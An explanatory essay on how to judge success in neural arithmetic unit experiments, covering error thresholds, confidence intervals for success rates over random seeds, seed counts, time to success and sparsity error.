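The table for two inputs shows why the threshold should depend on the input range. If we passed every run with an MSE below 100 billionths, a multiplier at the nearly perfect standard would pass on inputs from 1.2 to 6 but fail on inputs from 2 to 6. A multiplier with weights ten times as far from their exact values would pass on inputs from 0.2 to 2.

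Mistry and colleagues list three things that one could change in the method: the nearly perfect model, the measure of error and the value of ε. Whatever the choice, they want the threshold to depend on the task and the range, to be the same for all models compared on a task, and not to depend on the model under test. (Curry (2025), in *The Domain Mixed Unit*, breaks with the last two by computing a separate threshold for each unit.)

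A common threshold is still stricter for some units than for others, because the same shift in the weights produces different errors in different formulas. For example, when both weights are 0.99999 and the inputs are two numbers from 2 to 6, the MSE is about 71 billionths for the NMU and about 270 billionths for the multiplying NAC. The common threshold is 120 billionths, so the NMU passes and the NAC fails with identical weights. I think the common threshold is still the better choice for judging how accurately a network multiplies, but it does not measure how close the weights are to 1.

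Mistry and colleagues mention two alternatives to the MSE as a measure of error: the correlation between outputs and targets, and the average percentage error. Correlation would be a poor choice for exactness, since a network that always returned twice the right answer would have a perfect correlation of 1. Percentage error suits multiplication because the nearly perfect solution is off by 2ε, or 0.002%, whatever the range, so one threshold would serve for all the rows in the table. Percentage error works badly for subtraction, where the target can be close to zero and a tiny error becomes a huge percentage.

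Mistry and colleagues also suggest a much looser threshold for units like the NMU. It sets ε just under 0.5 to check whether the weights were heading for the right values before the penalty on weights between 0 and 1 began. This would help to locate a failure, but the check is unreliable. For ε = 0.49 and inputs from 2 to 6, the multiplication formula gives a threshold of about 164. An NMU with weights of 1 and 0.3 passes with an MSE of about 88, even though the penalty would then push the 0.3 towards 0 instead of the correct value, 1.

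### What a larger or smaller epsilon changes

The threshold is proportional to ε², so making ε ten times larger makes the threshold 100 times higher. Madsen and Johansen chose ε = 0.00001 without giving a reason. We can estimate how much larger or smaller ε could reasonably have been.

Rounding limits how small epsilon can be. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so with an epsilon below 0.00000003 the computer would round 1 − ε back to 1, making the nearly perfect solution exact. Rounding can also cause problems at much larger values of epsilon. In the 100-input subtraction task, the threshold of 0.000000014 corresponds to a typical error of 0.00012. An epsilon of 0.000001 would reduce that error to 0.000012. Single-precision numbers near 100 are already 0.000008 apart, and the network adds up 100 terms, so rounding alone might make an exact network fail.

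The upper limit on epsilon depends on which wrong rules we want to reject. With two inputs from 2 to 6, the adder with weights of 1.01 and 0.99 would pass if epsilon were slightly above 0.002. The linear rule fitted to products of numbers between 1 and 2 would pass only if epsilon reached about 0.25. An epsilon of 0.00001 is far below both values, so it rejects both rules.

A small epsilon can also exclude a run that has found the right rule but whose weights are still converging. Whether to count such a run as a success is partly a matter of taste. It does not yet meet the definition of an exact solution, but a little more training, or rounding the weights to the nearest whole number, might be enough.

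In many cases any sensible threshold gives the same result, because the errors of good and bad runs are so far apart. Schlör and colleagues trained their improved NALU to add two sums. After ten passes through the data, its loss was 0.0006 in the training range and about 450 billion outside it. They then switched on a penalty that pushed the weights and gates towards their intended values, and after five more passes the loss outside the range had fallen to about 0.00000000002. Without the penalty, that loss rose to nearly 900 trillion.

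When runs fall close to the threshold, researchers can check whether epsilon matters without retraining the networks. They only need to keep each run's test error and count how many runs pass at several values of epsilon.

### What an average error can hide

The threshold limits the average squared error, and a network can reach that limit in many ways. In the nearly perfect solution, all 200 first-layer weights contribute to the error, whereas a trained network might have 199 exact weights and one wrong one.

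Suppose that, in the 100-input multiplication task, one weight is 0.0009 where it should be 0. This error is 90 times epsilon, but the run still passes because its MSE on inputs from 2 to 6 is about 0.14, just under the threshold of 0.16. If the input with the bad weight were 1,000,000 while the others stayed near 4, it would add 900 to a sum that should be about 100. The extrapolation test shows that the network is accurate on inputs from 2 to 6, but a weight error this small becomes serious only on inputs far outside that range.

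A model can also meet the threshold while making large errors on a few test examples. With 10,000 examples and a mean squared error threshold of 0.16, the squared errors can add up to just under 1,600, so a single product could be wrong by almost 40 if all the others were exact.

Even rarer errors may not appear in the test at all. If a network fails on one input in 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. This would be a concern for a network with many thousands of weights, but it matters little for the small arithmetic units, whose formulas do not allow such isolated errors.

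A test also cannot detect errors on inputs outside its range. The multiplying NAC can pass on inputs from 2 to 6 even though it gets −3 × 2 wrong, because that range contains no negative numbers. Madsen and Johansen therefore repeated the multiplication experiment with other ranges. In one, they trained on inputs from −2 to 2 and tested on inputs from −6 to −2 and from 2 to 6.

### When part of the exact solution is unknown

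The construction requires someone to know the rule beforehand. This is easy in the arithmetic tasks, because the researchers chose the rule and generated the data from it. They do not need exact weights for every architecture they test. The same threshold can apply to a ReLU network and an NMU, because it depends only on the outputs. But the method does not help a scientist who has measurements and wants to know whether a network has learned the law behind them.

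In some tasks, we also know the rule for one part of the network but not for the rest. Madsen and Johansen built one from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. An image network takes each digit and outputs a single number, and an arithmetic unit multiplies a running product by this number. They trained the whole network on sequences of two digits and tested it on sequences of up to 20.

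Nobody can write down exact weights for reading handwriting, and small errors in reading digits grow when the network multiplies the digits together. If every digit comes out 1% too high, the product of 20 digits is 22% too high. Every run would therefore fail a threshold based on perfect reading.

They solved this by training the reference as well, with the arithmetic unit fixed at its correct weights so that only the image network learned. They repeated this with several seeds. The threshold is the upper limit of a one-sided 1% confidence interval for the MSE of these reference networks, so a run that passes is about as accurate as a network with the correct multiplication built in.

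This threshold is less clear-cut than the calculated one because it depends on how well the baseline networks happened to learn to read, and possibly on how many there were. If the interval is for their mean error, as the term usually implies, it narrows as the number of networks grows. With very many baseline runs, the threshold would lie just above the mean, and a large share of the networks with perfect multiplication would fail.

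### Whether a pass shows the intended logic

The network that reaches 9 as 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 comes from the MNIST task, and its trick works for every digit. An NMU with weight w turns a reading z into wz + 1 − w. For this to equal the digit d, the image network has to output

z = 1 + (d − 1)/w

With w = 0.1, it outputs 81 for a 9, 11 for a 2 and 1 for a 1, and the NMU converts each output to the correct digit. This works for any w above 0 and up to 1, but only w = 1 is the intended solution.

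If the image network reads perfectly on this stretched scale, every product is right for sequences of any length, so no threshold on the output error, however strict, could reject the network. But the NMU fails when it receives ordinary digits from another source, turning a 9 into 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

Madsen and Johansen's remedy was a further penalty during training. For a single weight it is

(1 − w)(1 − z̄)²

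where z̄ is the average output of the image network. At w = 1 the penalty is zero and the image network is free to output any digit. At smaller weights it pulls the average output towards 1, the number that leaves a product unchanged. If all ten digits are equally common, the solution with w = 0.1 has an average output of 36 and a penalty of 0.9 × 35², or about 1,100, so training has a strong reason to leave it.

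When they removed the penalty, the success rate stayed roughly the same, but the weights were quite different. Both kinds of solution met the criterion, and the only way to distinguish them was to inspect the weights.

A different problem arose in a related experiment, where the networks added digits instead of multiplying them. Madsen and Johansen trained on sequences of 10 digits and tested on sequences of up to 1,000. Without the corresponding penalty for addition, the success rate rose as the sequences got longer, even though longer sequences should be harder. Madsen and Johansen found that some networks had learned only the mean, which was enough to pass on very long sequences.

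If the success threshold is the error of a trained baseline, a network that cannot read the digits can pass on long sequences. A network that ignores the images and adds 4.5 for every digit makes both positive and negative errors, which partly cancel, so its MSE after n digits is about 8.25n. If the baseline reads each digit 0.1 too high on average, its bias accumulates and its MSE is at least 0.01n². After 100 digits, the MSE is about 825 for the network that ignores the images and at least 100 for the baseline. After 1,000 digits, it is about 8,250 and at least 10,000, so the network that ignores the images has the lower error. Madsen and Johansen do not accept such solutions as valid, because a sound network should pass at any sequence length.

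## Success rates over many random seeds and their confidence intervals

The success criterion classifies each run as a pass or a fail. Training an architecture from many seeds therefore gives a count of passes, such as 31 in 100 runs for the adding NAC paired with the multiplying NAC. Another 100 seeds would probably give a slightly different count, so the success rate needs a margin of error.

### From runs to a binomial count

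Let p be the underlying success rate, the share of runs that would pass if we could train from an unlimited number of seeds. If every run passes with probability p, independently of the others, the number of passes k in n runs follows the binomial distribution:

P(k passes) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If an architecture succeeds with probability p = 0.9 on each run, it has a 35% chance of passing all ten runs, a 39% chance of passing nine, and a 26% chance of passing eight or fewer. A perfect score is therefore quite likely even for an architecture that fails one time in ten.

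The formula requires independent runs, meaning that one run's result doesn't affect another's. Separate seeds normally ensure this, as long as every run is counted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) noted that papers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, often reported only the best few of several runs. An architecture with a success rate of 31% passes in about six runs out of 20, so its best five runs would usually all be passes.

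All runs must also use the same network settings, the same pass mark and the same method for choosing which saved version of the network to judge. Madsen and Johansen test each network every 1,000 steps and use the validation set to choose the version. If someone changed a setting after 50 of 100 runs and the success rate rose from 20% to 80%, the pooled figure would be about 50%, which is not the success rate for either setting.

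The training budget must be the same too, because some runs pass only late in training.

### What a seed controls

Besides the starting weights and the training examples, a seed may determine the order of the examples, random alterations to training images, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the variance from each of these sources on five tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis. They varied one source at a time over 200 seeds and held the others fixed. The choice of examples for the training set produced the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples or repeating the search for good settings.

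A study that varies only the starting weights therefore leaves out the largest source of variation. This should matter less in the arithmetic tasks, where the network sees new examples at every step instead of a limited set. But if 100 runs shared one unlucky stream of examples, many could fail for the same reason, and the margin of error would be too small because it is calculated as if the runs were independent.

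*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss of a language model with 300 million weights varies between training runs. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. However, each figure comes from only five models, and a standard deviation estimated from five results is typically off by about a third, so these differences could be chance.

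No seed seems to be reliably better than the others. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) tested the popular belief that seed 42 works better and found that none of five seeds was consistently better across language tasks.

### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Madsen and Johansen use the interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which contains every true success rate p for which the observed rate would not be unusual.

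Suppose the underlying rate is p. The observed rate k/n then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. The limits of the interval are the two values of p at which the observed rate is exactly that far away:

(k/n − p)² = z² · p(1 − p)/n, with z = 1.96

This is a quadratic equation in p. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the derivation in full. In terms of the counts, the solution is

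centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z / (n + z²) · √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 )

where z² is about 3.84. For 31 passes in 100 runs,

- centre = (31 + 1.92) / 103.84 = 0.317
- half-width = 1.96 / 103.84 × √(21.39 + 0.96) = 0.089

and the interval runs from 22.8% to 40.6%. As a check, take p = 0.228. The standard deviation is 0.042, and 1.96 times this is 0.082, which brings us from 22.8% to the observed 31%.

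The formula simplifies when all runs have the same result. If none pass, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), which for 100 runs is 3.84/103.84, or about 3.7%. If all pass, the lower limit is n/(n + z²), which for 25 runs is 25/28.84, or about 87%.

| Passes | Wilson interval | Normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| 31 of 100 | 23% to 41% | 22% to 40% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 0% |
| 98 of 100 | 93.0% to 99.4% | 95.3% to 100.7% |
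| 25 of 25 | 87% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

It takes 35 passes in a row to bring the lower limit above 90%, and 381 to bring it above 99%.

Even the Wilson interval is somewhat optimistic for very few runs. An architecture with a 44% success rate would pass all three of three runs with probability 0.44³, or about 8.5%, which is not especially rare. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial formula directly, has a lower limit of 29% for 3 of 3. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, which makes it wider than necessary in most cases, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's.

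### Why the normal interval fails near 0% and 100%

The last column of the table comes from the usual textbook formula,

k/n ± 1.96 · √( (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n )

The textbook formula calculates the standard deviation from the observed rate, whereas Wilson's method calculates it from each candidate value of p. After 25 passes in 25 runs, the observed rate is 1, so the textbook formula gives a standard deviation of zero and an interval with no width, even though the true rate could still be 90%.

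When almost all runs pass, the interval has nonzero width but can extend above 100%, as it does for 98 passes in 100 runs. With 100 runs, the interval extends above 100% when the failure rate is above zero but below 3.7%, and it extends below 0% when the success rate is in that range.

In practice, the normal interval misses the true rate too often. If an architecture has a success rate of 99%, every run passes in 37% of studies with 100 runs, and the interval is then exactly 100%, which excludes the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 200 data sets for each of 100 success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 observations, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer observations. They studied benchmark questions for language models, but the same mathematics applies to training runs that pass or fail independently.

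### Comparing two success rates

In Madsen and Johansen's 2020 multiplication experiments, the NMU passed in 98 of 100 runs and a modified multiplying NAC passed in 93. Can we conclude that the NMU is more reliable?

Fisher's exact test is one way to decide whether the two units differ in reliability. Nine of the 200 runs failed, two with the NMU and seven with the other unit. If the units were equally reliable, nine failures would be split at least this unevenly 17% of the time. This probability, the p-value, is above the conventional 5% threshold, so the difference is not statistically significant.

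An interval for the difference is more informative. Bowyer and colleagues mention a method by Newcombe that combines two Wilson intervals. The interval is 93.00% to 99.45% for the NMU and 86.25% to 96.57% for the other unit. The observed difference is 5 percentage points, and its limits are

- lower: 5 − √( (98 − 93.00)² + (96.57 − 93)² ) ≈ −1.1
- upper: 5 + √( (99.45 − 98)² + (93 − 86.25)² ) ≈ 11.9

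The NMU could be slightly less reliable than the other unit or almost 12 points more reliable.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation for small samples. It first assumes that all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely, then updates this with the counts. For 98 and 93 passes, it gives a probability of about 95% that the NMU has the higher rate. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 17%, which looks much weaker, partly because the test counts uneven splits in both directions and is known to be conservative with small samples. I read the two results together as moderate evidence for the NMU, but not enough to rank the two units with confidence.

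The two intervals here overlap between 93.0% and 96.6%, but this does not show that the rates are equal. Two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. For example, with 95 and 85 passes out of 100, the Wilson intervals are 89% to 98% and 77% to 91%, yet Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The common check for overlap is too strict because it in effect requires the difference to exceed the sum of the two margins of error. Independent errors partly cancel, so the margin for the difference is smaller than that sum.

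A non-significant result may only mean that there were too few runs, as Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) stress in *How Many Random Seeds?*, so it does not prove that two architectures are equally reliable. To argue that they are, one would have to decide how large a difference matters and then show that the confidence interval contains no difference that large in either direction. An interval from −1 to 12 points would fail this test at any reasonable threshold.

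Testing many pairs of models makes false positives more likely. Madsen and Johansen list 11 models for multiplication, which makes 55 possible pairs. If all 11 were equally good, a test with a 5% false positive rate would find two or three significant differences on average. Colas and colleagues suggest dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, which is simple but makes real differences harder to detect.

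### How many seeds are needed

Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level. A standard approximation for the number of runs per architecture is

n = 7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance. To tell 90% from 99%,

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0099) / 0.0081 ≈ 97

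so a study needs about 100 seeds for each architecture. Fisher's test is slightly more demanding, and with 100 runs each it would detect this difference about 76% of the time.

| Success rates | Runs per architecture |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 |
| 90% and 99% | 97 |
| 80% and 90% | 197 |
| 93% and 98% | 266 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 |
| 99% and 99.9% | 1,057 |

If the true rates were 98% and 93%, 100 runs per unit would have been too few to show the difference reliably. Ten runs each would probably have been enough to show the much larger gap between the NMU and the original multiplying NAC, which passed in 31 of 100 runs. For example, 10 passes in 10 runs against 3 in 10 gives a p-value of 0.003.

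Advice on seed counts first developed in reinforcement learning, where researchers compare average scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds differed. Colas and colleagues similarly got a p-value of 0.031 when they compared two groups of five runs of the same program.

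They recommended choosing the number of seeds by a calculation like the one above, based on a pilot study of at least 20 runs. The pilot must be that large because a standard deviation from a few runs tends to be too low, and the calculation then gives too few seeds. In one of their examples, the calculation gave 17 seeds with the correct standard deviation but only 7 with an underestimate that could plausibly come from five pilot runs. For success rates, the calculation requires only a guess at the two rates, because the variance of a pass or fail is p(1 − p).

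Bouthillier and colleagues later proposed comparing algorithms by the probability that one beats the other in a single run. If two architectures have true success rates of 98% and 93%, only the first passes in about 7% of paired runs, and only the second passes in about 2%. Both pass or both fail in the other 91%, so the choice between them would rarely matter to someone planning to train only once.

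Researchers generally do not yet follow this advice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, calculates that confirming a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 99 seeds for each version when the standard deviation between runs is 5 points. It adds that almost nobody runs that many.

### Why runs often fall into two groups

A success rate suits tasks in which each run either learns the rule or misses it by a wide margin. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that this happens beyond arithmetic units.

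In one experiment, small language models were trained to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" This example fits two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. Every question in the training data fit both rules. The test used sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second rule works.

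They trained 80 models for each set-up, each with a different random seed. Most six-layer models scored 100% on the test and some scored 0%, depending on which rule they had learned. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. If 70 of 100 six-layer models had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their mean would also be 70%, but no model would have scored close to that. The same mean can therefore describe an architecture that is consistently mediocre or one that learns the exact rule in most runs.

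The runs split here because both rules fit the training data equally well, so small random differences decide which one a run learns. Arithmetic units can split in a similar way. Madsen and Johansen found that the NALU's gate settled on addition or multiplication almost at random. Once the gate has shut out the correct NAC, that NAC receives no training signal, so the run is unlikely to recover.

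Zhao and colleagues also trained models on addition, with 200 seeds for each model size. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40. At many sizes, the runs formed one group with high accuracy and another with low accuracy. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily conclude that the ability appears suddenly at a certain size.

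The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, based on the model's largest loss on any symbol of the answer. In the question task, a statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that the distribution of losses has a single peak. They ran this check because all-or-nothing scoring can turn a modest difference in accuracy per digit into a large difference in score. A 40-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so if errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 99% of the time would score 67%, and one at 90% would score only 1.5%. Other researchers have explained sudden jumps in ability in this way.

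The same caution applies to the success criterion, because it divides runs into two groups even when there is no natural gap between them. A plot of the test errors shows whether there is one.

Averages with error bars can hide failures. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two algorithms on 59 simulated control tasks with 100 seeds per task. Only about a third of the resulting distributions were compatible with a bell curve, and some had two peaks. In one two-peaked case, where the task was to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, and none of the failed runs fell within one standard deviation of the mean.

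In general, when results have two peaks, the usual error bar of one standard deviation does not include the failed runs' score of 0 as long as those runs are in the minority. If a share q of runs scores 0 and the rest score h, the mean is (1 − q)h and the standard deviation is h√(q(1 − q)), so the mean minus one standard deviation is above 0 whenever q is below one half.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) popularised a more robust average, the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results. It is useful for comparing algorithms over many tasks, but on a single task it would ignore failed runs if they made up no more than a quarter of the total. The paper also proposed plotting the whole distribution of scores, which shows these failures.

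Results across seeds do not always form two peaks. Tanaka and Mahmood found little variation between seeds in ordinary image classification. Zhao and colleagues found a single smooth peak in the training loss of the same language models whose scores on harder tests formed two peaks. Results seem to vary most between seeds on inputs unlike the training data, which are the inputs used for the success criterion.

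### When a hundred runs are not possible

The method requires repeated training runs, which take too much compute for large language models. Even research groups with substantial computing power usually train each large model once.

*PolyPythias* (2025) adds nine training runs with new seeds to the one existing run at each of five smaller model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was highly consistent across seeds, with a few outlying runs. But ten runs per size can easily miss occasional failures, since a failure that affects one run in ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in any of them.

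We also can't assume that large models vary across seeds as small ones do. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in their seeds. The models first became more alike and then diverged. Later in training, the larger ones became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. A success rate measured on a small model could therefore greatly underestimate the rate for a large one.

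Zhao and colleagues tried a substitute for full retraining that needs less compute. They replaced the last attention layer and output layer of a finished language model with random weights, then trained it further with 80 different seeds. When a tenth of the training data came from the multiple-choice test MMLU, models with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One group scored close to 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Models with 1.5 billion weights all scored around that level or above. Because all 80 runs started from the same finished model, the method measures only the variation from the replaced layers and the further training, not how often the original training would have succeeded.

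Even a few full runs can support some conclusions. One pass shows that the architecture can learn the task, within the limits of the success criterion. Three passes out of three make a success rate below 29% unlikely, by the more cautious interval. Comparing two architectures takes slightly more runs. If all three runs of one pass and all three of the other fail, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.10. With four runs each, the p-value is 0.03, so four runs each is the minimum for a significant result.

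Someone who only wants to know whether one trained model has learned the rule has to test that model's outputs or examine its weights, and does not need to train with more seeds.

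## Time to success, sparsity of the weights and the cost of repeated runs

In the 2020 experiments by Madsen and Johansen, networks of two NAUs and networks of two adding NACs both learned addition in all 100 runs, so the success rate doesn't distinguish them. They did differ in how long they took to pass and in their final weights. When the success rate is low, it also matters how many runs it takes to get one working network.

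### Time to success

Madsen and Johansen measure speed by the time to success, the number of steps before a run first passes. They test every 1,000 steps, so the times are accurate to 1,000 steps. They report the mean over the runs that passed, with a 95% confidence interval.

Times cannot be negative, but a bell curve fitted to widely spread times would extend below zero, so Madsen and Johansen use a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. The interval contains every mean for which some gamma curve fits the observed times nearly as well as the best one. They concede that the gamma distribution may not be the perfect choice.

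It fits some of their results badly. The NAU's median time on addition was 18,000 steps and its mean was 390,000, so half of the runs passed within about 18,000 steps and the rest needed roughly 770,000 on average. Even if the slow runs had all taken equally long, the standard deviation would be at least 370,000 steps, giving a margin of error of about 73,000 for 100 runs. The published margin is only about 40,000. When times are this skewed, the median and a plot are more useful than the mean.

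The training schedule also affects the time to success. The network that pairs an NAU with an NMU learned subtraction in 56 of 100 runs. Those 56 runs took 1.0 million steps on average, with a margin of only about 580 steps, so practically all of them succeeded just as the penalty on weights between whole numbers started. Their time to success therefore depends mostly on when Madsen and Johansen chose to start the penalty.

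### Runs that never pass

Failed runs have no time to success, so the averages leave them out. This can make an unreliable network look fast. On addition, ReLU networks passed in 62 of 100 runs, and those 62 took 76,000 steps on average. The other 38 had not passed after 5 million steps. The NAU's mean time was five times as long, but all of its runs passed.

A shorter training budget would make the bias worse. If training stopped after 2 million steps, every run that now succeeds later than that would count as a failure, and the mean time to success would fall even though no run had become faster.

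The standard remedy comes from survival analysis, the statistics of times until an event. It treats a failed run as censored, meaning that its time to success is unknown but above 5 million steps. When every run has the same budget, we can plot the share of all runs that have passed by each step. The curve for ReLU levels off at 62%, and the curve for the NAU reaches 100%. The adding NAC paired with a multiplying NAC never reaches 50% on multiplication, so it has no median time within the budget. The published median of 2.8 million steps covers only the 31 runs that passed.

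We can also fit a distribution to all the runs. Let f(t) be the probability density of passing at step t, and S(t) the probability of not having passed by then. The fit maximises

∏ f(tᵢ) over the passed runs × ∏ S(5,000,000) over the failed runs

In the simplest case, a run has the same chance of passing at every step, and the estimated mean time is the total number of steps in all runs divided by the number of passes. For the paired NACs, this is

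(31 × 3.0 million + 69 × 5 million) / 31 ≈ 14.1 million steps

As an estimate of how long a run would take, this assumes that every failed run would pass eventually. That is doubtful for arithmetic units, since some runs get stuck for good. A model by Fernández Barrero (2011), in *Reliability of Performance Measures in Tree-Based Genetic Programming*, seems more suitable. It separates whether a run succeeds from when it does:

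P(t) = p · F(t)

Here p is the probability that a run succeeds by the end, and F(t) is the share of successful runs that have passed by step t. He developed it for genetic programming, which evolves computer programs through random changes and selection.

### Averages over two or seven passes

When few runs pass, the published averages can contradict each other. Networks of two linear layers passed on subtraction in only 7 of 100 runs. For these networks, Madsen and Johansen give a median time to success of 3.3 million steps and a mean of 1.4 million, with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.1 million.

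An interval for the mean can exclude the median without any mistake, as the NAU's does on addition. Here, however, the two averages are incompatible. The median of seven times is the fourth smallest, so four runs took at least 3.3 million steps. Even if the other three had passed immediately, the mean would be at least

4 × 3.3 million / 7 ≈ 1.9 million

The best-fitting gamma distribution has the same mean as the data, so a correct fit could not give 1.4 million. The fitting procedure may have failed on so few values, or one of the numbers may be a misprint.

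The NALU has a similar problem, as it learned to take a square root in only 2 of 100 runs. Its median time to success is 2.6 million steps and its mean is 3.3 million, although the median and mean of two values should be equal. (They can differ if the software takes the smaller value as the median.) The upper end of the interval is 5.1 million steps, which is longer than the runs lasted. With so few successful runs, it would be better to list the individual times.

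### Which version of the network has to pass

A run's test error can rise again after the run has passed. Madsen and Johansen time a run by its first passing check, but they also choose one version of each network by its validation error. It is not entirely clear from their description how they count a run that passes at some check but whose chosen version fails.

The two rules could give different success rates. With a check every 1,000 steps, a run of 5 million steps has 5,000 chances to pass, and if a flawed network's error fluctuates around the threshold, it might fall below it once. Judging only the version with the lowest validation error avoids this. It is also closer to what a user could do, because choosing that version doesn't require the answers to the extrapolation test.

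### Sparsity error

The sparsity error measures how far a network's weights are from the values −1, 0 and 1:

sparsity error = the largest value of min(|w|, |1 − |w||) over all weights w

For weights of 1, 0.98, 0.03 and −1, the distances are 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0, so the sparsity error is the largest of these, 0.03. The training penalty uses the average distance instead, which one bad weight among 200 would barely change. The name "sparsity error" is a little misleading, because "sparse" normally means that most weights are zero, but a network whose weights are all 1 has an error of 0.

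For weights between −1 and 1, the error lies between 0 and 0.5. Madsen and Johansen calculate the confidence interval for its mean from a beta distribution scaled to this range. A beta distribution can take many shapes between two fixed limits. In plain linear layers, the error can exceed 0.5 because the weights are unrestricted. A weight of 2, for instance, has a distance of 1.

Madsen and Johansen rightly report the sparsity error only for runs that passed, because a network can have a sparsity error of zero and still add the wrong inputs.

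| Operation | Network | Success rate | Mean sparsity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Two adding NACs | 100% | 0.23 |
| Addition | Two linear layers | 100% | 0.25 |
| Addition | Two NAUs | 100% | 0.00003 |
| Multiplication | Adding and multiplying NAC | 31% | 0.0006 |
| Multiplication | NAU and NMU | 98% | 0.0000004 |

The adding NACs passed in every run with weights about as far from whole numbers as those of the plain linear layers. To see how this is possible, take the miniature task with addition in place of multiplication:

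(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄

The first layer can split x₃ between its two outputs:

- first output: x₁ + x₂ + 0.23x₃
- second output: x₁ + x₂ + 0.77x₃ + x₄

With weights of 1 and 1, the second layer adds these up to exactly 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄. The answer is correct for every input, but the sparsity error is 0.23. Any other split that adds up to 1 works equally well, because the output depends only on the combined effect of the two layers. Exact addition therefore does not require whole-number weights.

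Multiplication does not allow this freedom. For inputs of 1, 1.2, 1.8 and 2, the two outputs above are 2.614 and 5.586. Their sum is 8.2, which is correct, but their product is 14.6 instead of 13.2. The only other way to write a × b as a product of two weighted sums is to multiply one sum by a constant and divide the other by it. In the NAU and NMU network, any constant other than 1 or −1 would put some weights outside the permitted range. An NMU weight below 1 would add an unwanted constant to its factor. Therefore, when the first layer of this network has two outputs, every exact solution to the multiplication task has a sparsity error of zero.

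So the sparsity error adds little information to a pass on multiplication, but on addition it shows whether the first layer has formed the two intended sums. This matters to anyone who wants to read the rule from the weights or use the first layer elsewhere. To check addition itself, one can multiply the weights along each path from input to output and add the products for each input. In the miniature task, the totals are 2, 2, 1 and 1 regardless of how the first layer splits x₃.

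### The number of runs for one success

An architecture that often fails can still be useful if its users can train it repeatedly and keep a run that passes. John Koza introduced a measure of this cost for genetic programming in 1992, under the name computational effort. If each run succeeds with probability P, all R runs fail with probability (1 − P)ᴿ. Setting this equal to 1 − z, where z is the desired probability of at least one success, gives

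R = log(1 − z) / log(1 − P)

With z = 99%, the two multiplication networks need

- paired NACs, P = 31%: log(0.01) / log(0.69) ≈ 12.4 runs
- NAU and NMU, P = 98%: log(0.01) / log(0.02) ≈ 1.2 runs

Rounded up, that is 13 runs for the paired NACs and 2 for the NMU network. A run took about eight hours on one processor core, so these add up to 104 hours and 16 hours. Measuring one of these success rates with 100 runs took about 800 hours. In total, Madsen and Johansen ran 19,150 experiments, which would take about 17 years on a single core.

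The formula gives the number of runs to plan for if they all start at once. If we train one at a time and stop at the first success, we need 1/P runs on average, or about 3.2 for the paired NACs. The average number of steps is again the total steps over all runs divided by the number of passes. This holds even if some runs would never pass, because we abandon them after 5 million steps.

| Operation | Network | Mean steps, passed runs only | Mean steps per success |
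|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Adding and multiplying NAC | 3.0 million | 14.1 million |
| Multiplication | NAU and NMU | 1.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Addition | Two ReLU layers | 76,000 | 3.1 million |
| Addition | Two NAUs | 390,000 | 390,000 |

The ReLU network needs a fifth as many steps as the NAU network if we count only the successful runs, but eight times as many if we also count the failed ones.

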